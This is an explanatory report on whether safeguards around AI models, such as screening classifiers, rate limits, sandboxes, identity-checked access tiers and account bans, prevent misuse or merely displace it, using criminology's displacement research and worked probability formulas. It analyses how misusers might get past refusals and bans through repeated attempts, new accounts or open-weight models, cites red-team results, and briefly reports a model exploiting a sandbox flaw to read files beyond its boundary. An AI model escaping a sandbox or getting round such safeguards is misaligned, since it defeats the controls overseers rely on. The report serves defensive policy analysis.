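# Do External Safeguards on AI Models Displace Misuse or Reduce It?

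## What counts as an external safeguard, and what does displaced harm mean?

External safeguards are controls that AI developers place around a model, such as software that screens requests, caps on use, customer identity checks, and account closures. They are distinct from training the model itself to decline harmful requests. An old objection from the study of crime prevention is that a person blocked in one place may do the same thing elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. An external safeguard reduces total harm if displacement is rare, but it does little more than change which company's product is misused if displacement always happens and takes the misuser no extra effort.

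OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which it is hard to tell whether a safeguard displaced misuse or reduced it. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The draft plan had six elements, including negative comments about Takaichi and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was evidently under way. The report included five of the six planned elements. OpenAI banned the account, and its investigators found online posts that matched the report and did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

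The refusal may have achieved nothing, since the campaign went ahead after a pause of about two weeks at most. It may instead have lowered the campaign's quality, since hardly anyone saw the result. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv reached 108. But the low numbers could have other causes. The user reported that social media platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI did not establish which tool, if any, replaced ChatGPT in the planning, though the user's reports on the wider programme mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines. Judging the refusal's effect would require comparing the campaign with the one that ChatGPT's help would have produced, which nobody observed.

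When a provider blocks someone, how much of the intended harm is prevented, and how much happens elsewhere? Answering this requires fairly precise definitions of the safeguard and of what happens after the block.

### Refusals and the controls around a model

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm. The people who misuse models have little in common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from the developer of the Claude models, includes suspected government hackers, state propaganda bodies, companies that sell spyware, criminals seeking money and lone political activists. There is no reason to expect all of them to react to an obstacle in the same way.

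A refusal is the model's own trained tendency to decline a harmful request. An external safeguard is a control that the provider builds around the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, makes the underlying distinction between an AI model, the trained artefact, and an AI system, a product that someone builds with the model. Refusals belong to the model and external safeguards to the system. The Takaichi planner first encountered a refusal and later an external safeguard, a ban.

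External safeguards come in several kinds. A screening classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. A rate limit caps how much one account can use a model in a given time. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the reach of an AI agent, a model that acts by running programs or using websites. An access tier reserves a level of capability for users who meet a condition, such as proving their identity or profession. An account ban ends a user's access to the service.

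*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards by purpose instead. System safeguards prevent people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the product, access safeguards keep them from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The difference between the first two matters a good deal for displacement, because a user blocked by a classifier still has an account and may ask for something else or lose interest, while a banned user who wants to continue has to find another way in or another tool.

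Each of these controls works only while users reach the model through the provider. That is no longer necessary with an open-weight model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as one whose weights anyone can freely download. The weights are the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the controls stop working once people download the model. A developer can ship a content filter with the weights, but whoever runs the copy can switch it off. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot ban accounts or notice patterns of use. It also cannot recall the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the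 previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the AI Security Institute calls system, access and maintenance safeguards "largely infeasible" once the weights are public. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen its customers, but not people who run their own copies. Refusals are trained into the weights, so downloaded copies include them. However, they are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

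A downloaded model is therefore one possible substitute for a service that has blocked someone. A substitute is any other model, account, tool or method that gives the person enough of what the first one offered, and how much is enough depends on the job. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A better comparison for judging displacement is with the actor's next best substitute, which may well be another AI model. For example, a leading model might make a fraudster ten times as productive as they would be without AI, while a free model makes them nine times as productive. The leading model's uplift is large by Anthropic's measure, but banning the fraudster from it cuts their output by only a tenth.

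### Where blocked crime can go

Criminologists studied the same problem with locks and guards long before chatbots existed. They use the term "situational prevention" for reducing crime by changing the immediate opportunity rather than the offender's character. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines it as measures, aimed at highly specific forms of crime, that alter the immediate environment to make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. Standard examples are steering locks, entry phones and baggage screening, and UNODC's *Situational crime prevention*, a United Nations teaching module, extends the idea to firewalls and malware detection. External safeguards on AI fit the definition fairly well. A classifier adds effort, monitoring that can end in a ban adds risk, and a rate limit reduces the reward from any one account. Displacement is a concern because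 none of these safeguards removes the motive for misuse.

The usual list of forms of displacement comes from the criminologist Reppetto, who set out five in 1976. Barr and Pease added a sixth in 1990, the replacement of one offender by another. The AI examples below illustrate these categories and are not reports of what misusers do.

| What changes | In ordinary crime | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
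| Place | A burglar moves to another neighbourhood | A banned user signs up with another provider |
| Time | A burglar who cannot work at night works by day | A misuser waits for a later open-weight release that can do what today's services block |
| Target | A robber picks a victim who is less well protected | A scammer with cruder messages looks for people who are easier to fool |
| Method | A shoplifter changes technique when the store hires guards | A propagandist writes the posts by hand |
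| Type of offence | A burglar takes up shoplifting | A would-be hacker takes up a fraud that needs no code |
| Offender (disputed) | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | Another gang takes up the scam that a banned gang was running |

These forms of displacement don't always fit AI misuse neatly. A chatbot is both a place a misuser goes and a tool they use, so switching chatbots could count as a change of place or of method. The forms can also occur together, as Hesseling points out in *Displacement* with the example of a burglar who changes neighbourhood, tactics and hours all at once. Similarly, a scammer who loses access to a strong model might settle for a weaker one and therefore target more gullible victims. The label matters less than counting every form, since someone who counts only moves to rival chatbots will miss the propagandist who has gone back to writing without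 AI.

Whether replacement counts as displacement is disputed because no individual offender has moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *Defining Displacement*, excludes it because it defines displacement as the changes offenders make so that they can continue to offend. That definition is reasonable, but the harm to victims is the same either way. Replacement has some practical importance for AI because banning one user leaves the service as open as before to others. A newcomer may take the banned user's place even if the banned user gives up crime for good, whereas a classifier that blocks a kind of request blocks it for the newcomer too.

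Even the five undisputed forms have unclear boundaries. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, observes that researchers have chosen definitions to suit their data, so the same behaviour could count as displacement in one study but not in another. Motive also matters. An offender who turns to a second crime because it looks more lucrative, and not because someone blocked the first, has not been displaced, but crime figures don't distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises with AI misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes actors who appeared to be using several AI models for a single purpose, and the Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) had investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes. Someone who already uses two models or runs four scams may rely more on one of them after a ban, but the presence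 of a second model or scam is not by itself evidence that the ban caused its use.

Definitions of displacement also differ on whether the offender must have encountered the safeguard directly. Clarke and Mayhew, whom Barnes quotes, apply the term only to people whom the measure itself prevented from offending. Barnes would include a burglar who hears of an arrest in one neighbourhood and goes to another without ever trying the first. The AI equivalent is a person who hears that one company watches its users closely and never opens an account there, so no company's records will show that person.

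Analysts must also decide how long after a safeguard blocks someone to keep counting later misuse as displaced. In a study of burglars, Bennett and Wright counted an offender as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. At the other extreme, any later crime counts. Barnes even imagines a "generational" version, in which young offenders rob shops because security technology closed off bank burglary before their time. A one-day window would miss a misuser who waits months for an open-weight release, while an unlimited window would attribute everything the person did afterwards to the safeguard. Gabor, another criminologist in this debate, thought the right definition lay somewhere between the extremes. That is sensible, but analysts still have to choose a window and justify it.

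### From counting moves to weighing harm

Displaced crime need not be as bad as the crime it replaces. Barr and Pease called displacement benign when the new pattern does less damage than the old one would have, for instance because the new offences are less serious, are spread across a wider group instead of falling repeatedly on the same few victims, or spare children and the elderly. Displacement is malign when it leads to worse harm than the measure prevented. A fraudster who loses an automated chatbot and has to type every message reaches fewer people in a day, so the displacement is benign. It would be malign if a blocked user moved to an open-weight model on a private machine, where no provider could notice and warn anyone, and carried out a more dangerous plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of unmonitorable misuse among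 the risks of open-weight models. Losing the ability to monitor misuse can make harm to a victim more likely, though it is not itself such a harm.

A barrier can also reduce crime beyond the places, people, offences or hours it covers. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for this effect. If a scammer loses an account with one provider, assumes that every other provider watches just as closely, and gives up, the ban has also protected providers that took no action.

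The net effect of a safeguard is the harm it prevents minus the harm that reappears elsewhere because of it. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a measure removes 100 crimes from one area, but 50 appear in another. The net reduction is 50 crimes, which is still a substantial benefit.

That sum treats all crimes as equal. To allow for severity, let P be the harm prevented where the safeguard operates, d the number of displaced offences for each one prevented, and s the average harm of a displaced offence relative to an original one. Leaving diffusion aside,

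net effect = P × (1 − d × s).

If P is 100 and d is one half, displaced offences that are just as harmful as the originals (s = 1) leave a gain of 50. If they do half the damage (s = 0.5), the gain is 75. If they do three times the damage (s = 3), the result is −50, so the measure increases total harm even though half of the offences never reappeared. When every offence reappears (d = 1), the safeguard still reduces harm as long as s is below 1. Barnes likewise argues that prevention can succeed even when displacement is complete.

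Whether a safeguard displaces misuse or reduces it is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on both d and s. The common complaint that misusers will just use another model concerns only d. The other quantity, s, depends on how good the other model is, how long the switch takes and whom the misuser can still reach afterwards. Neither number includes the burden on honest users, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, so a safeguard can reduce harm on balance and still not be worth having. For the plan against Takaichi, d looks like 1, because nearly all of it came back within weeks, but s is unknown.

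## How do refusals and external controls stop a misuser?

A model's safeguards act on a misuser at different times. An access tier with an identity check applies before the first request, refusals and screening classifiers act on each request as it arrives, and account monitoring uses the record that builds up afterwards. The timing affects displacement because someone turned away at sign-up still needs a tool for the whole job, while someone banned after three weeks may already have most of what they wanted.

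### Trained refusal

Whether a model refuses a request depends mainly on the wording of the request, the earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions the provider has added (the system prompt). The model normally has no record of what the same person asked in previous conversations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a generally available model, reports tests of refusals alone, without the classifiers and monitoring that the company adds in production. Testers sent single harmful prompts in seven languages, covering 16 policy areas, and counted a response as a failure if it helped with the harm. The failure rate was 5.33% over the API, the interface for other software, with no system prompt. It was 0.47% on the consumer site Claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions. This roughly elevenfold reduction required no retraining. Anthropic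 graded strictly, and many of the failures advised against drug use but included procedural detail, so the higher rate overstates how often the model gave out something dangerous.

The same tests found that Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It declined none over the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many professional cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Refusals are also less dependable over long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes loosened a limit it had already set, and the company lists this as something to improve.

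Refusals and screening usually operate together, so it is hard to tell which one stopped a request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test that separates them, using requests for advanced cybersecurity work such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with screening and 2.0% without it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for approved users, completed 95.0%. Trained refusal therefore accounted for nearly all the blocking on these requests. Screening matters more for requests that the model would otherwise answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of those come from defenders doing legitimate work.

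### Screening classifiers

Anthropic's cybersecurity screening for Fable 5.1 has two stages. First, a probe, which is a small detector that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, checks all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cyber work. A second language model then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Running the second model on only part of the traffic presumably reduces cost and delay. In Anthropic's own test, the classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example.

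On most of Anthropic's products, the system sends a blocked request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well on them as Opus 4.8 would have. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic itself supplies the substitute, blocked misuse may return at once, and d, the share of misuse that returns, could be close to 1. But s, the relative harm of what returns, should be lower because the weaker model gives worse help.

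Classifiers read text and can't observe intent, which is a serious limitation in fields where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and sets a different response for each. Dual-use activities serve both attack and defence. The prohibited group covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware, and Anthropic intends its classifiers to block all such requests. For general users, the classifiers also block high-risk dual use. Anyone may ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled programs because attackers use that technique more often than defenders do. Anthropic accepts that this stops some people with innocent reasons.

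Biology is harder still, because requests for help with legitimate research can look alarming. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked rather than hold the whole model back for weeks or months. After release, it rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that the new version had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly went through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

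An 85% cut is relative, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests a classifier still blocks. That number can be large even when the classifier is accurate, because most users aren't misusers. Suppose that 1,000 of a million cybersecurity requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests are harmless.

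Published figures on false alarms are patchy, and some of the more informative ones come from benchmark tests, where nobody intends harm. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on tasks that safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a plain average across tasks, safeguards diverted roughly 15% of them. The same article reports a much larger drop on graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, though blocked questions may not be counted the same way in both scores.

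Later versions seem to interfere less with legitimate work. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, though still more than its less capable Opus 5. For the newest models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a science benchmark, while Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. OpenAI also warned, before releasing its Astra model, that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

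### Account monitoring and bans

Monitoring covers a user's activity across many requests, and some misuse is visible only at that level. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. It matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). One espionage group had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike them, it had linked the steps of an attack into one largely automated operation.

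Waiting for a pattern means that a ban comes late. The median account in the study had used Claude for 16 different techniques. That may overstate the usual delay, since Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough recorded activity to classify. Anthropic had caught all 832 accounts, so the data can't show what share of misusers it catches.

Discovering misuse late can still improve the earlier defences, whether or not the banned person gives up. Anthropic used the study's findings to update its classifiers and probes, so a technique that investigators noticed in one account may trigger a block in another.

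Monitoring affects honest users mostly by reducing their privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of data from its Mythos models by default, so that it can look for misuse. For customers whose contracts say the provider keeps no data, Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Monitoring also depends on where the customer buys access. Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automated flags in October 2026, so Anthropic limited its programme for security professionals there.

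### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Suppose that each try at a refusal has a 1% chance of slipping through, and that tries are free. All of 100 tries fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds with probability 63%. In general, for a chance p on each of n tries,

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

After 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A lower p makes this chance rise more slowly, but it cannot prevent eventual success if the number of tries is unlimited.

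Bans are a much better defence against long operations than against someone who wants a single answer. If each harmful request has a 2% chance of leading to a ban the misuser can't get around, a project that needs 100 requests has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of finishing, while one that needs five has a 90% chance.

They also help in the second case. If a misuser needs one success and keeps trying, with a 1% chance of success on each try and a 2% chance of a ban after each failure, the probability of getting the answer before a ban is 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34%. Without bans, the misuser would be certain to succeed eventually.

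All of this assumes that the ban applies to a person, when the provider has in fact closed an account. Let r be the probability that the provider recognises a banned user who comes back, and keeps them out for good. If the misuser always comes back, and a is the 34% chance of success on each account,

probability of eventual success = a ÷ (1 − (1 − a) × (1 − r)).

| Chance of recognising a returning user (r) | Chance that the misuser eventually succeeds |
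|---|---|
| 100% | 34% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% |

Recognising every returning user is hardly better than recognising 90% of them, but a provider that recognises only 10% loses most of the benefit of banning. For the project of 100 requests, a misuser who returns unnoticed and picks up where they left off loses about two accounts on average and still finishes, so the ban only inconveniences and delays them. Later sections cover what users actually do after a ban.

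The formulas also assume independence, meaning that each try has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but real safeguards don't work that way. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and obtained useful information on two, both dual-use. That 1% success rate doesn't mean that 100 tries at any given question would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The safeguards may be weak on those two questions and strong on the other 198, in which case 100 tries at a randomly chosen question would still have only a 1% chance of success.

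Uneven odds make refusals more effective than the simple formula implies, but they make bans less effective. Suppose that half of all harmful projects are easy to spot and face a 4% chance of a ban at each request, while the provider never notices the other half. The average chance is still 2%, but 51% of projects now reach 100 requests, compared with 13% if every project faced the same 2% chance, because all the unnoticed projects get that far. Suspicion that builds up over an account's history makes bans more effective, since a tenth odd request is more likely to draw attention than the first.

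The same difficulty affects safety testing. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 without obtaining anything an attacker could use as a weapon. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, any rate above about 0.045% would have produced at least one success with 95% probability. This result is reassuring about the kinds of prompt the firm tried, but it is weaker evidence about kinds nobody thought of. Anthropic describes getting past its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

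### Rate limits and sandboxes

A rate limit requires no judgement about content, and it works best against misuse that needs volume. If an account is capped at 500 messages a day, a spammer who wants 50,000 different messages needs 100 days to generate them. A rate limit doesn't stop someone who wants one dangerous answer, because that takes a single request, which any usable cap allows.

A limit can still help against a misuser who needs only a single answer, because it slows down the attempts. At ten tries a day, the 100 tries in the example above take ten days instead of a few minutes, which gives a monitoring team more time to notice. Like a ban, a limit depends on the provider's ability to tell when several accounts belong to one person. It also hinders honest heavy users, since a company that summarises thousands of documents may look much like a spammer by volume alone.

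Many usage limits exist for commercial reasons and do less for safety. On Anthropic's Max subscription, for example, Mythos 5.1 and the Fable models share an allowance of up to half the weekly limit, but subscribers can pay for more, so the limit makes heavy use more expensive without capping it. OpenAI uses delay more directly as a safeguard. According to its troubleshooting guide, its safety systems can block, slow or reroute a cybersecurity request before the model completes it.

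A sandbox can prevent damage even when every other control has failed to stop a harmful request. An agent without an internet connection can't attack a website, whatever its instructions, but it can't look anything up online either. Sandboxes can also have flaws. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in one and read files beyond its boundary. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

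The larger limitation is that a provider can enforce a sandbox only where it runs the agent itself. On a customer's machine, the customer sets the boundaries. OpenAI advises the security teams that use its cyber models to run them in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and strongly encourages them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen. A misuser has no reason to follow this advice. In most cyber misuse, the misuser probably controls the machine. Of the users whom Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which typically runs on the user's own computer. Sandboxes are more useful against an agent's mistakes, or against outsiders who hijack it, than against misuse by the person running it.

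### Access tiers and identity checks

An access tier lets the provider ask users for evidence about themselves before their first request. Without that evidence, a classifier can only estimate from the text whether a request for an exploit comes from a defender. The provider can then loosen the other controls for users who pass and keep them tight for everyone else.

Anthropic first released its most capable model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, while it studied the model's offensive abilities so that it could design safeguards before attackers could use those abilities. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available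 only to applicants the company has vetted.

For security work, the vetting takes place through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as of October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
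| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide a legal name, address and registration number, and the higher tiers also require proof of professional security work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for the top tier. Some activities are banned in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Approved users may still encounter refusals and false alarms when doing permitted work.

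OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for verified defensive work and a Red tier for authorised offensive testing. Checks on individuals include a government ID and the kind of customer screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Access tightens as the models become more capable. According to OpenAI, Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards are relaxed only for Red members. The first Astra model was the first that OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level of concern. Before release, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, strengthened monitoring and planned to open its advanced cyber abilities at first only to a group of testers.

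Both companies have similar arrangements for biology. Anthropic has the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI offers its general-purpose models to vetted organisations after they supply details of themselves and their intended use, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A more specialised model has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

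An identity check confirms who someone is but does not predict what they will do. Its main benefit may be making bans easier to enforce, because a returning user is easier to recognise from a passport than from an email address. Approved users also risk losing their access if they misuse it. But verified access is valuable, so others may want to steal or borrow it. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key and forbids anyone from reselling or sharing access. Anthropic has required some organisations to replace access keys every seven days, and it approves work for outside clients separately.

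Access tiers exclude some honest applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* may turn an organisation away because of its legal environment, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, or a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies, none of which implies wrongdoing. Administrative errors can also cut off access. OpenAI removed some Blue members after discovering a fault in its own verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A later section considers whether such delays hold back defenders more than attackers.

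### How refusals and external controls differ

| | Trained refusal | External safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past conduct | Usually the current conversation | Monitoring and bans draw on the account's history |
| Updating | New training, or a new system prompt for smaller changes | New rules, classifiers or permissions around an unchanged model |
| After release of the weights | Stays in the copy, but users can remove it | Ends on copies that people run themselves |
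| Burden on legitimate work | Needless refusals | False alarms, waiting, identity checks, loss of privacy |

External controls differ from refusals partly in how quickly a provider can update them. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier over several weeks while Fable 5 stayed in service. A provider can close an account even faster. Speed helps when misusers adapt or when the first version of a safeguard is too strict.

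External safeguards can also vary by customer. Anthropic gives Mythos to a vetted laboratory and Fable to everyone else without training two models, whereas a refusal trained into the weights applies to every customer. OpenAI found this with Daybreak Blue. Lifting the screening for approved defenders raised the completion of advanced cyber requests by only half a percentage point, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to handle those requests.

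A model can be trained to refuse more strictly without turning down more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also turned down fewer harmless ones. Better training can reduce needless refusals for everyone, including people who wouldn't pass an identity check or don't want to take one.

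## What happens to crime when opportunities are blocked?

Since the 1970s, criminologists have studied what offenders do when something blocks them, mostly among burglars, robbers, drug dealers and prostitutes. They find that, on average, blocking displaces less crime than critics usually assume. But most of the careful studies measure crime moving from one street to the next, whereas a blocked AI user is more likely to change tools or victims.

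### Two views of a blocked offender

On the "hydraulic" view, crime has causes that a lock doesn't affect, such as an offender's character or need for money, so a roughly fixed amount of it will happen whichever opportunities are blocked. In the formula for net effect given earlier, d (the number of displaced offences for each one prevented) would always be 1. Only changing the offenders, or the conditions that produced them, would reduce crime.

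In the rational-choice view, which the criminologists Cornish and Clarke applied to displacement in 1987, offenders weigh the reward of a crime against its effort and risk, often hastily and with poor information. An offender who can't commit the planned crime will switch only if the next best crime is still worth the trouble. Suppose a burglar values a night's work at £100 on a familiar street and £40 on the next best street, after allowing for effort and risk, and values a night at home at £60. If new locks make the familiar street hopeless, the burglar stays at home. A burglar who values a night at home at only £20 moves to the next best street, but gains less from each night's work and may go out less often. The hydraulic view describes the special case in which every offender has another crime available that is better than doing nothing.

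The criminologist Nick Tilley challenges the hydraulic view by asking whether crime would rise if everyone removed all their security. Almost anyone would say yes, and if removing security adds crime, then installing it must have prevented some. This seems right, but it is weak evidence for the effect of adding one more lock. Removing every lock makes every target easy at once, while a burglar who meets a single new lock can still try the other houses on the street. An AI industry in which nobody screens requests differs in a similar way from one in which a single provider starts to.

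When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing an offence. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The 43% figure is not an estimate of d, because it is based on what burglars said they would do, some of those who went looking would have found nothing suitable, and a burglar who gave up for the day could come back the next.

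Offenders give up partly because unfamiliar targets are harder and riskier. People learn about places through their daily routines, so a burglar knows the streets around home, work and friends' houses, including who is likely to be in and how to get away. The criminologist John Eck proposed in 1993 that displacement becomes less likely the further an offender has to go from what they know, a pattern he called familiarity decay. It applies to methods and victims as well as places. It is also a reason to look for displaced crime close to where it used to happen, as most evaluators do.

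The two views disagree most about diffusion of benefits, the fall in crime that sometimes occurs just outside a protected area. If the total amount of crime is fixed, blocking it in one place should make crime nearby rise or, at best, stay level. On the rational-choice view, crime nearby can fall, because offenders rarely know exactly where a crackdown ends and may overestimate its reach, or may decide that finding a safe place to offend is no longer worth the effort.

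### The count across 102 evaluations

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, the approach that external safeguards on AI most resemble. Many evaluators had checked for more than one form of displacement, or had checked several times, so the review covers 572 examinations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the breakdown by type.

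| What might have changed | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Criminologists often cite the overall result as showing that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement, but that depends heavily on the first row, place, which comes from studies of neighbouring streets. When place is excluded, evaluators found displacement in 84 of 300 examinations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). For target and method together, which matter most for AI, they found displacement in 37 of 129 examinations and diffusion in 25. Displacement was still absent in most cases, so these figures don't support the hydraulic view.

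Evidence is weakest on changes of method, the form of displacement most relevant to AI. Evaluators looked for displacement to other places more than five times as often as they looked for changes of method, and the evaluations that did consider method were generally not designed well enough to give a reliable estimate. The higher rates for changes of time and target may be inflated, because evaluators may have checked for those changes mainly when they already suspected them.

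Counting studies in this way also hides the size of the effects. For example, four schemes might each prevent 100 crimes, while crime nearby falls by five for each of two schemes, stays the same for the third and rises by 150 for the fourth. A tally would show twice as much diffusion as displacement, although crime in the surrounding areas rose by 140 overall. Guerette and Bowers partly addressed this by measuring the size of the effects in the 13 studies with suitable data. Where crime had moved nearby, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area. In two older reviews, Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies, and Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies.

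### Measuring how much crime moved

The usual measure of size is the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson introduced in 2003. It compares the change in crime next to a protected area with the change inside it. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011), set out the calculation, which requires crime counts for three areas: the protected area A, the neighbouring area B where displaced crime would most likely go, and a control area C that reflects the general trend. With 0 for the period before the scheme and 1 for the period during or after it,

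weighted displacement quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0).

The denominator measures the scheme's success and should be negative, because crime in A should fall relative to C. The numerator measures the change in crime in the neighboring area.

Suppose that crime in A falls from 200 to 120 and crime in B rises from 300 to 315, while C stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.315 − 0.300 = 0.015 and the denominator is 0.120 − 0.200 = −0.080, so the quotient is −0.19. About a fifth of the reduction in A, 15 crimes out of 80, moved to neighboring area B, which leaves a net reduction of 65 crimes.

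| Quotient | Meaning, if crime fell in the protected area |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Crime fell even more next door |
| Between 0 and 1 | Crime fell next door, but by less |
| 0 | No displacement or diffusion |
| Between −1 and 0 | Part of the gain moved next door |
| −1 | All of it moved, so there was no net benefit |
| Below −1 | The scheme was worse than doing nothing |

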